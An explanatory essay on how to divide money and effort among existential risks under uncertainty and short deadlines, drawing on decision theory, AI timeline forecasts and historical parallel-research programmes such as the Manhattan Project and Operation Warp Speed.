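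Uncertainty is a reason to spread a budget across several risks when funders can learn from what they fund. Small grants may reveal which risk funding reduces most, and the funder can then move the rest of the money to that risk. The value of learning depends on having time to act on the results, so a near deadline weakens the argument. A funder who wants to avoid the worst mistakes, rather than simply maximise the expected chance of survival, also has a reason to spread the budget.

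The ranking may also be wrong. If A's true responsiveness is 0.25 instead of 0.4, the two ratios are equal and an even split is best. Below 0.25, B comes first. Errors of that size are common in this field. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments, while accepting that governments still have to set priorities. Discarding the forecasts doesn't favour either spreading or concentrating the budget, since a government without them must still decide how much to spend on each threat.

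Very low risk estimates deserve special suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of error alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. It therefore makes sense to keep checking threats that look negligible, but rarely to spend much on them, because eliminating a risk of one in a million can't add more than one in a million to the chance of survival.

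### Money from other donors

Few funders act alone, and the model can easily include other donors' spending. Each unit another donor spends on a risk raises that risk's ratio by one, just as the funder's own money would. If another donor has already put 0.75 into A, A's ratio is 2.0 and the next donor should split her money evenly. If the other donor has put in 1.0, A's ratio is 2.25, and the next donor should put her first 0.25 into B even though A is the graver threat.

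Other donors' spending therefore gives each funder a reason to avoid popular risks, but not necessarily a reason to spread her money across several. A donor with 0.25 to give in that situation should give it all to B. The world can cover many risks even if each donor funds only a few, and this specialisation saves everyone from having to understand every threat. 80,000 Hours relied on this kind of division of labour when it left biosecurity and nuclear security to others. The arrangement fails if every organisation makes the same calculation at once and moves to the same threat, or if no one else funds the remaining risks.

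Donors also react to one another. If a foundation intends to bring A's funding up to a fixed target, a gift to A lets it spend less there and perhaps more on B, so the gift in effect goes to B. A donor therefore has to estimate how others will respond to her gift, as well as what they have given so far. These responses matter less if the deadline is too close for other donors to change their plans.

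### The optimiser's curse

A funder who ranks threats by estimated benefit and picks the top one will tend to pick one that she has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if the estimates have no overall bias, because the estimates that are too high are more likely to rank first than those that are too low.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* on the EA Forum reproduces, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With ten such options the figure is about 1.5, and with a hundred it is about 2.5. A longer list of threats therefore makes the highest estimate overstate the chosen option's value by more. The disappointment is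 smaller when the true values lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their figures.

The remedy they propose is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the funder decides what a typical option is worth, m, and how widely true values vary around it, with standard deviation τ. If an estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and everything follows a normal distribution, the corrected value is

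corrected value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

A larger error brings the corrected value closer to m. Suppose spending on a typical threat yields 2 units of benefit per dollar, so m is 2, and τ is also 2. A speculative threat has an estimate of 10 and an error of 4, while a well-studied one has an estimate of 6 and an error of 1. The corrected values are 3.6 and 5.2, so the well-studied threat now ranks first.

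If every estimate is equally uncertain, the correction leaves the order unchanged, so the funder should expect less from the top option but still choose it. But the correction also narrows the gaps between the options, which can affect how she should divide a budget. If she moves her estimates of responsiveness for A and B halfway towards their average of 0.35, the ratios become 1.33 and 1.85, and A's best share of a budget of 1 falls from 87.5 to about 76 per cent. Overall, the correction slightly favours spreading the budget and strongly favours well-studied threats over speculative ones.

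It is hard to say how much to correct estimates for existential risks. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) found that a correction of this type reduced bias in real evaluations at Meta Platforms, where the company can measure results and compare them with its early estimates. Nobody can do that with human extinction, so the choice of m and τ is a judgement. Two people who agree on every estimate can rank nuclear war and AI in opposite orders because one of them distrusts speculative estimates more.

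## Whether a nearer deadline makes work on a threat more valuable

People who agree on how serious a threat is can still disagree about when to work on it and what to do first. Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* sets out the main reasons why an hour of work may be worth far more at one date than another. He assumed the deadline was decades away, and much of his advice changes if it is close.

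### Early work and late work

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that distant threats are hard to see clearly. A researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI wasn't the main danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that laws would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought research this specific could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later on.

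Other work is worth more if it comes early. Course setting means working out whether the effort is heading in the right direction, and correcting a mistake sooner brings longer benefits. Self-improvement covers education and anything else that makes a lasting improvement to what people or organisations can do. Growth means using effort now to have more of it later, for instance by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth is the number of stages that must be done one after another, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least certain about this kind, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

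Ord used a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended spending a decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth before doing most of the specific research. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was credible, to attract academics or to keep donors interested.

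With only three years left, most of that order reverses. Researchers can see the threat more clearly, so they lose less by working on it directly, and they have no better time to wait for. Growth loses most of its advantage, because a movement that grows by 15 per cent a year becomes 66 times as large in thirty years but only about one and a half times as large in three. A three-year degree ends at the deadline, leaving no time to use it. Money and political influence can still go to whatever turns out to matter, but only if somebody can use them in time. A project with five one-year stages that must be done in order will fail however many people join it, and a project with three has to start at once.

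The value of course setting is harder to judge. A correction now would improve only three years of work, but people working on the wrong things will have few later chances to switch. A short deadline therefore makes some work more valuable and other work nearly worthless. With so little time, recruitment, which is much of what 80,000 Hours does, has to aim at people who can be useful within months.

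### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Ord's argument assumes we know roughly when the threat will arrive. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asks which date to prepare for when nobody knows it. He compares the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives within twenty years (S) with the problem of making it safe if such AI arrives twenty to seventy years from now (L).

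The value v of a little extra work on a problem X is the chance p that people will have to face it, multiplied by the chance m that the extra work solves it:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

To estimate m, Cotton-Barratt starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. If each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the answer, going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years adds as much chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000, at a tenth of the cost. Returns are then logarithmic, and one more unit of work is worth about 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do on the problem before they need the solution. A further factor, n, allows for nearsightedness. The comparison becomes

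v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The third ratio measures the advantage of a near deadline. People will have much less time to work on the early problem than on the later one, and the world will be poorer during that time, so each unit of work makes up a larger share of the total.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, eight for the first ratio and five for each of the others.

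| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing the early problem ÷ chance of facing the late one | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to the early problem ÷ relevance to the late one | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the late problem will receive ÷ total for the early one | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done on the late problem ÷ work done on the early one | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Extra work on the early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable, even though AI was more than four times as likely to come late.

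That model assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that work attracts more work, so that raising the total done so far by 1 per cent leaves it 1 per cent higher at the deadline, whenever that comes. With logarithmic returns, 1 per cent more work adds the same chance of success however large the total is, so the deadline doesn't affect the value of work today. That work is more valuable when people have done less so far, because a small total is easier to raise by 1 per cent. The result is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so late-scenario work was about 1.5 times as valuable as early-scenario work.

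Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. But the inputs are very uncertain. Combining the lowest guesses gives 0.12 in the first model, and combining the highest gives 153. The result also depends on assuming diminishing returns. If returns were linear, the total amount of work would make no difference, and the first model would give 0.22 × 1.5, or 0.33, a threefold advantage for the late scenario.

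In 2015, as Cotton-Barratt wrote, almost everyone thought AI much more likely to come late. If the two scenarios are equally likely and the other medians stay the same, preparing for early AI is worth 15 times as much as preparing for late AI in the first model, and 3 times as much in the second. If exactly one of the two scenarios will happen, preparing for early AI is worth more once the probability of the early scenario exceeds about 6 per cent in the first model, or 25 per cent in the second.

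The other inputs are also dated. If people have by now done three times as much work on early scenarios as on late ones, and the two are equally likely, then under the second model further work on the early scenario is only one third as valuable, and the late scenario again has the advantage.

### How much a nearer deadline changes

The early scenario's threefold advantage shrinks as people act on it, so it doesn't justify putting everything into that scenario. With the 2015 medians, the advantage disappears once the early problem's expected total rises from a tenth of the late problem's to about a third. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither scenario was better by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity in one would often be better than an ordinary one in the other. He suggested separate efforts aimed at different dates instead of a single strategy for both.

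He also thought that short deadlines favour simplifying assumptions. A team with decades can look for methods that would make any advanced AI safe, while one with a few years may do better to assume a particular kind of AI and solve the problem for that case. The second team will have wasted its work if the assumption is wrong, but the comprehensive approach might not produce anything in time.

His appendix applies the same formulas to any two risks, so they can be used to add the missing timing to the calculation for the hypothetical team of ten. Based only on the number of people already working on each risk, one extra person was five times as useful on the pandemic as on climate change. But the 300 people on the pandemic would contribute only 1,500 person-years before its deadline in five years, whereas the 1,500 on climate change would contribute 45,000 before its point of no return in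 thirty. The team is funded for five years, so each member adds five person-years, which is 1/300 of the pandemic total or 1/9,000 of the climate total. Pandemic work is then thirty times as valuable. Early work on climate change could close part of the gap if it shapes what the other 1,500 people do.

A nearer deadline doesn't necessarily make a career more valuable. If the pandemic's deadline moved from five years to ten and the workforce stayed at 300, each person-year would achieve half as much, but someone who stayed until the end would work twice as many years, so her total contribution would be the same. With the nearer deadline, each year of her work achieves more, so she loses more by delaying, and she is free sooner for other work if humanity survives. Her total contribution is larger only if a later deadline would have let the field grow, making her a smaller share of it.

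Like Lenton and colleagues' emergency formula, this one fails when the deadline is very close, because 1/r keeps rising even when nobody can finish anything in time.

### What survival is worth at different dates

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models assume that solving the early problem is as good as solving the late one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, drops that assumption. They define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline is true. To decide where to put effort, a person multiplies leverage by the probability of that timeline.

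They consider three dates by which AI might do all the research that improves AI, without human help: the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). Like *Beyond Existential Risk*, they distinguish work to prevent the catastrophe, here an AI takeover, from work to improve the future if people avoid a takeover.

The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without one, so someone trying to prevent one should also ask how good the future would be if she succeeded. A later date has some advantages here. AI would probably improve more gradually, giving institutions more warning, and people would understand the situation better. But an authoritarian China would be more likely to lead, and the world would spend more years exposed to engineered pandemics and great-power war before more advanced AI could help prevent them.

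In the appendix, Taylor and MacAskill each estimate four probabilities and multiply them. The result is a value for the future on a scale where 0 is an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable outcome. The table gives Taylor's figure first.

| Chance, if there is no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
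| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold some power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They go on to reflect and bargain well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future** | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Each probability is conditional on success in the rows above it. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, so her published total of 0.14 slightly overstates the disadvantage of long timelines.

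Taylor's first row depends on two dangers, one from China that is greater at later dates and one from the United States that is smaller. For 2027, she gives China a 10 per cent chance of a decisive lead and the United States 85 per cent. She estimates that a tiny group would take control in about half of the Chinese cases and 22 per cent of the American ones, which adds about 5 percentage points of risk from China and 19 from the United States. For 2045, China adds about 25 points and the United States about 2. The total risk is lowest at dates between 2027 and 2045.

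On these estimates, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more on medium timelines than on short ones. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on medium timelines would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on short timelines.

Taylor's values are several times MacAskill's, yet both rank medium timelines first. That agreement is weak evidence, since they worked on the estimates together and describe many of them as guesses. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. They think the main lesson is the need to count the value of survival at all.

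### Workers and donors

MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear that bar, and should concentrate on short timelines. They expect takeover risk to be higher if AI comes soon, and fewer people will have had time to work on it. They advise donors, however, to plan for dates closer to 2035. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, a fixed sum of money is worth more when the deadline is near, because it makes up a larger share of the total, but this assumes donors can turn money into useful work quickly. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, because it takes time to set up new organisations and train new researchers. With longer timelines, donors could build up gradually, and might have a period in which they could pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research while those systems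 are still under human control.

They tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, focus on timelines of ten years or more. Such work achieves nothing if AI takes over first, and they think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes later. They are unsure whether the work would get easier. People would have more time to learn what helps, but those who worry about AI risk now have unusually close links to the leading companies, and could lose that influence if governments took over the projects or China moved ahead.

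This limits MacAskill's earlier argument that a short timeline for AI brings many other challenges forward. The challenges may well arrive together, but if timelines are very short, an experienced researcher could still do the most good by preventing an AI takeover. A group that also plans for longer timelines has more reason to keep the longer list of challenges.

### Forecasts made or published in 2026

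All these models need a probability for each date, and forecasters differ widely. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. A year earlier, the date had been 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

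80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the average forecast in February 2026 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In April and May, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that AGI exists. The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

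| Forecast | When made | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI, including general robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |
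| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Part of the spread comes from the different events, since AI could take over AI research years before it can do every physical job.

The AI researchers' answer gives roughly even odds of "soon", by which Cotton-Barratt means within twenty years, and so produces the results of 15 and 3. The answer about occupations would bring the odds back towards those of 2015. The expert panel's figures imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 60 per cent chance between then and 2100. If 2039 is the dividing line, the odds of soon to later are one to three, and the models give 5 and 1. The November forecast doesn't fit either model well, because guesses about two decades of work don't apply to a single year.

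Forecasts can also change faster than people can change their plans. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029. Less than three months later, all the forecasters thought 2027 likely. The largest cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4 per cent.

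There is some reason to give the shorter forecasts extra weight. The two expert surveys predate METR's report. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred, although the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply. His evidence makes 2027 less certain, but an early date is still quite possible.

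These differences matter more than MacAskill and Taylor's 30 to 50 per cent. Someone who thinks medium timelines are twice as likely as short ones should plan for short ones only if she could reduce takeover risk about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in them as in medium ones. If she thinks short timelines are twice as likely, the figure falls to 0.6 to 0.8, so she should plan for them even if she could achieve somewhat less there.

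### Hedging and betting

In January 2026, in the forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, Ord complained that effective altruists' hedge against early AI had become "more of a full-on bet". He developed the point in March in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 3 years to 100. He advised governments and universities to prepare more for early AI, because the world would be least ready for it, but suspected that people already working on AI risk were neglecting later dates.

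Ord pointed out that by 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, other companies may lead, and China may make its own advanced chips. Plans built around today's companies and officials could be useless by then. People who tie their warnings to a particular year may also lose credibility when it passes. Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, had thought people would avoid preparing for early AI because they would probably look foolish afterwards, even if the small chance of it had justified the work.

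In the comments on the EA Forum's version of *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the date was uncertain but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. He argued that work is easier to target when the world has changed less, that short timelines are riskier and so most work can achieve more in them, and that people think better about concrete, near events. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain more useful if AI came later than work aimed at long timelines would be if it came sooner.

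If Greenblatt is right about that last point, we lose little by betting on an early date. His point is plausible for much technical research. MacAskill and Taylor agree that work on short timelines can build a research community that later turns to other problems, but they warn that people can't always postpone long-term work without loss. For example, waiting until 2032 to start building an AI safety community in China would mean losing six years of growth. Greenblatt thought the best objection to his view was that improving the future might deserve a large share of the effort and might have more leverage on longer timelines, though he didn't accept either claim at the time.

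Another commenter thought people were hedging too little against early AI, and argued that researchers studying problems other than alignment were assuming they had time to solve them. If AI comes soon, they won't have that time, and alignment research will also be less likely to succeed. Delaying AI therefore looks better by comparison, though it may not be possible.

Ord showed how to judge a slow project using the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book kept 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. It would be the better choice if, with enough time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick alternative. It would have to do more than twice as much good with Greenblatt's 50 per cent chance within five years, and more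 than five times as much if the chance is 80 per cent. Ord guessed that an option that would otherwise be a person's best remains the best about half the time if it takes five to ten years to produce results. He acknowledged that the present neglect of AI safety can be an even stronger reason for direct work now.

After the November forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a good plan shouldn't need more time than 2027 allows and should have a fallback if the crucial events come later. He thought the chance of AI replacing human AI researchers in 2027 was somewhat below 50 per cent. Few individual projects can meet both conditions. A book takes too long, and a campaign that uses up all its money and public trust within a year has no fallback. A field can meet both if some people take on work that will be finished within months and others accept the risk of finishing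 too late.

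## How many options to examine when there is little time

A group that has settled on a threat and a rough deadline still has to find a response. Time spent comparing responses leaves less time to carry one out, so the group has to decide how many to examine and how closely. This differs from dividing money among risks, because the comparison produces only information and the group may end up acting on just one response.

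### Breadth and depth

When time is limited, one can examine many options briefly or a few in depth. Decision researchers call this the breadth–depth dilemma. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a graduate student looking for the most promising research field. She can take one course in each of many fields or several courses in a few, and she has to enrol before any classes start.

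In their model, each option has an unknown probability of success. The decision-maker has a fixed number of samples, and each sample is one trial of one option. She allocates all of them in advance, sees which trials succeeded, and picks the option that now looks best. If every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and she gives L samples to each of M options, the one she picks will have an average success probability of

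U = 1 − [1^M + 2^M + … + (L + 1)^M] / [(L + 1)^M × (L + 2)]

A random pick would average 0.5. The formula gives these results:

| Samples | One sample per option | Two options only | Best even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 4 options, once each: 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 5 options, twice each: 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 10 options, ten times each: 0.87 |

Sampling every option once can't raise the average above two-thirds, because many options succeed in their single trial and she can't tell which of them is best. Sampling only two can't raise it above two-thirds either, because the better of two random options is often mediocre, even though she learns a lot about both.

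With up to five samples, it is best to try as many options as possible, once each. Beyond about seven samples, the best number of options grows roughly with the square root of the number of samples. Someone with 100 samples, who could try 100 options once each, should try only about 10.

A short deadline is a reason to examine fewer options and to examine each one less closely, but it doesn't justify studying one or two favourites in detail. Cutting the budget from 100 samples to four reduces the number of options to examine from ten to four, and the samples per option from ten to one.

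When good options are rare, it is better to examine more options with fewer samples each. If the average success probability is only 0.25, sampling each option just once is the best plan for a total of up to about ten samples. That limit rises steeply as good options become rarer still, and falls to three when the average is 0.75. Moreno-Bote and colleagues expect the best number of options to examine to be smaller if some already look better than the rest.

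*Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2022) models a decision-maker who can divide her time among options as finely as she likes. How many she should examine depends on the total time multiplied by how much the options differ in value, relative to the noise in what she observes. When this quantity is small, she should divide her time equally among exactly five options, however the values are distributed. It can be small even for a team with months to work if the possible responses are hard to tell apart, which is probably common for threats that have never occurred.

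Plans in which each choice leads to further choices need a different kind of search. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* finds that the best policy is usually to follow only two branches at each stage and look far ahead. Following more branches helps mainly when fewer than about ten samples are available or good outcomes are rare.

A searcher who sees results along the way can also try many options once, then sample again only those that did well. This suits the hypothetical team of ten, which would need a year to search all twelve pandemic responses fully. If a week is enough for a rough look at each, the team can screen all twelve in under three months, spend a month on each of the best three, and still finish in time for a response that must start within six months.

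### Apricot buyers

In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (2022), Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues studied how people handle the dilemma by asking 126 participants to buy imaginary apricots. In each round, a participant faced 10 or 32 suppliers and received between 2 and 32 coins, each of which bought one trial apricot. After spending every coin, the participant learned which trial apricots were good and then ordered 100 from a single supplier. The average share of good fruit was 25, 50 or 75 per cent, depending on the block of rounds.

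With two or three coins, people sampled almost as many suppliers as they had coins. At the largest budgets, they sampled only about 40 per cent as many suppliers as they had coins, and spent the remaining coins on sampling the same suppliers again. But they adjusted too little to the quality of the market, sampling too few suppliers when good fruit was rare and too many when it was common. In the poor market, their orders contained about 9 per cent less good fruit than the best strategy would have produced. In the other markets, they contained 2 to 3 per cent less. These figures cover only the rounds in which the best strategy was to sample some suppliers repeatedly.

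People also searched too narrowly when they had just left a rich market, and too widely when they had just left a poor one. Somebody who comes to existential risk from a field where most sensible ideas work might therefore search too narrowly, which the experiment suggests does the most harm where good options are rare. The experiment limited coins rather than thinking time, so it doesn't show how people search in a hurry.

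### When a short horizon discourages exploration

According to a well-known argument, people with little time left should stop exploring and use what they know. The argument comes from explore–exploit problems, in which a person chooses repeatedly, receives a benefit each time and learns as she goes.

Suppose a familiar method yields 5 units of benefit a year. A new method yields either 8 or nothing, with equal probability, and a year's trial reveals which. The trial year yields 4 on average, so it costs 1 unit. In each later year, she can use whichever method is better, for an average of 6.5, a gain of 1.5. With n years left, the trial is worth

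1.5 × (n − 1) − 1

That is a loss of 1 with one year left, a gain of 0.5 with two, and a gain of 12.5 with ten. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* (Vidal, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments found the same pattern in people, who explore more when they will have more chances to use what they learn.

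This doesn't contradict the advice to spread a small number of samples widely. The apricot buyer earns nothing while sampling and makes one purchase at the end, so she gives up no good fruit by trying another supplier. The person with the familiar method gives up part of a year's benefit for information, and needs later years to recover it. A short horizon leaves that person few chances to use the information, whereas a small budget limits how much the buyer can collect, and she can still use whatever she learns for her one important choice of supplier.

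Groups working on existential risk can face either problem. A group that has no working response and will adopt only one is in the buyer's position. A laboratory that already screens orders for synthetic DNA faces the other problem, because every month its staff spend testing an untried method could be a month of weaker screening. The laboratory has good reason to stop experimenting as the danger approaches.

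### Attempts in parallel

Trying several approaches at once can make up for a lack of time. Suppose each approach takes two years and has an independent 30 per cent chance of success. With four years left, one team can try two approaches in sequence, with a 51 per cent chance (1 − 0.7²) that at least one succeeds. Five teams that each try a different approach now have an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) and finish with two years to spare, but they do two and a half times as much work.

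The gain may disappear if one team has to split into five. If each fifth of the team has a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt, two rounds of five attempts succeed 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent if the team stays together. If each has only a 6 per cent chance, a fifth of the original, they succeed 46 per cent of the time, and the team does better staying together. Splitting and staying together are equally good when each fifth has a chance of just under 7 per cent.

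Halving the deadline to two years does not change that point, because either plan then has time for only one round. But small teams may also be slower. If each needed all four years, they would have time for only one round, and each would need a 13 per cent chance of success for the five together to match the undivided team. With a two-year deadline, all five would finish too late. A near deadline is therefore a good reason to add teams, but a much weaker reason to divide an existing one.

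These figures assume that the approaches fail independently. Extra approaches add much less if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose that assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that each of the five approaches works 60 per cent of the time if it is. Each approach still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but trying five at once succeeds only 49 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent for trying two in sequence.

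### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson worked out the case for parallel research at RAND, an American research organisation that advised the Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he thought the strategy most clearly suitable when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

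*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts the example from Nelson's 1961 paper. The Air Force wants a new fighter and builds one or more prototypes. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design. If the Air Force finds a good design, completing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, completing the fighter takes another $100 million and 50 months. The last column adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

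| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from completing a bad design. If delay also costs money, three are best. If each month of delay cost $5 million, five would be slightly better than four. Greater urgency is therefore a reason to examine more designs, provided the Air Force can fund them all at the same time.

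Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any plan in the table, but takes 65.7 months. It is the better choice only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

The two methods can also be combined. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5 per cent chance of success, and a funder wants a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts more projects each period as the deadline approaches (6, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17) and stops as soon as one succeeds. If an early project succeeds, the funder avoids paying for most of the others.

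### Several routes to an atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, and scientists disagreed about the best method. According to the US Department of Energy (2010), many at first favoured the centrifuge, which received much of the early funding. In July 1941, a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a porous barrier. The committee dismissed the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation and the production of plutonium in a reactor.

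By the spring of 1942, the Americans had "plenty of money, but too little time". On 23 May, the scientists in charge recommended pushing ahead with gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation and the reactor, all as fast as possible. They did so because they couldn't identify a clear front-runner, Gosling explains in the official history. (Scherer counts five routes, each with an expected cost of about $100 million.)

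They did narrow the list once they knew more. That autumn, the committee considered relying solely on electromagnetic separation but was talked out of it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 12 November, they dropped the centrifuge because, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, the experimental machine achieved only 60 per cent of the separation that theory predicted. A plant that had seemed to need 6,000 centrifuges might therefore need 25,000. Full-scale machines also shook violently, and their motors and bearings kept failing. Limited research continued until January 1944, when the project's director, General Groves, decided that extending it wasn't justified.

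The remaining three methods went to full-scale plants without the usual pilot stage. According to Atomic Archive, President Roosevelt approved what became an investment of more than $2 billion on 28 December 1942. Scherer writes that gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

So the early American favourite failed, and two of the methods that the British committee had dismissed supplied material for the bombs. The programme later added a fifth method, liquid thermal diffusion, which an American committee had decided in 1940 wasn't worth pursuing. The project shows how badly experts can rank options before testing them, although, as a famous success, it can't show how often parallel programmes merely waste money. It is also a good example of the waves that the breadth–depth theory recommends, since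 the expensive commitments came seven months after the decision to keep all four methods.

### Six vaccines at once

In 2020 the US government took a similar approach to Covid-19 with Operation Warp Speed. HSToday reported that vaccine development typically takes about ten years or longer, and that the programme spent more than $10 billion on six candidates. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that officials had chosen candidates that stimulate immunity in different ways. This reduced the risk that one scientific mistake would make them all fail. Companies also saved time by overlapping some trial phases.

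Two vaccines had emergency authorisation by February 2021 and three by August, according to GAO. On 11 December 2020, the makers of another vaccine postponed it until late 2021 because it produced too weak an immune response in older people, according to the online encyclopaedia entry *Operation Warp Speed*. If the government had backed only that vaccine, the country would have waited about another year.

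Extra successes were useful here because several companies could supply more doses than one. Scherer notes that the case for parallel work is stronger when a second success adds something to the first. An extra vaccine or method of making fissile material can add something, but a second international treaty banning the same technology probably can't.

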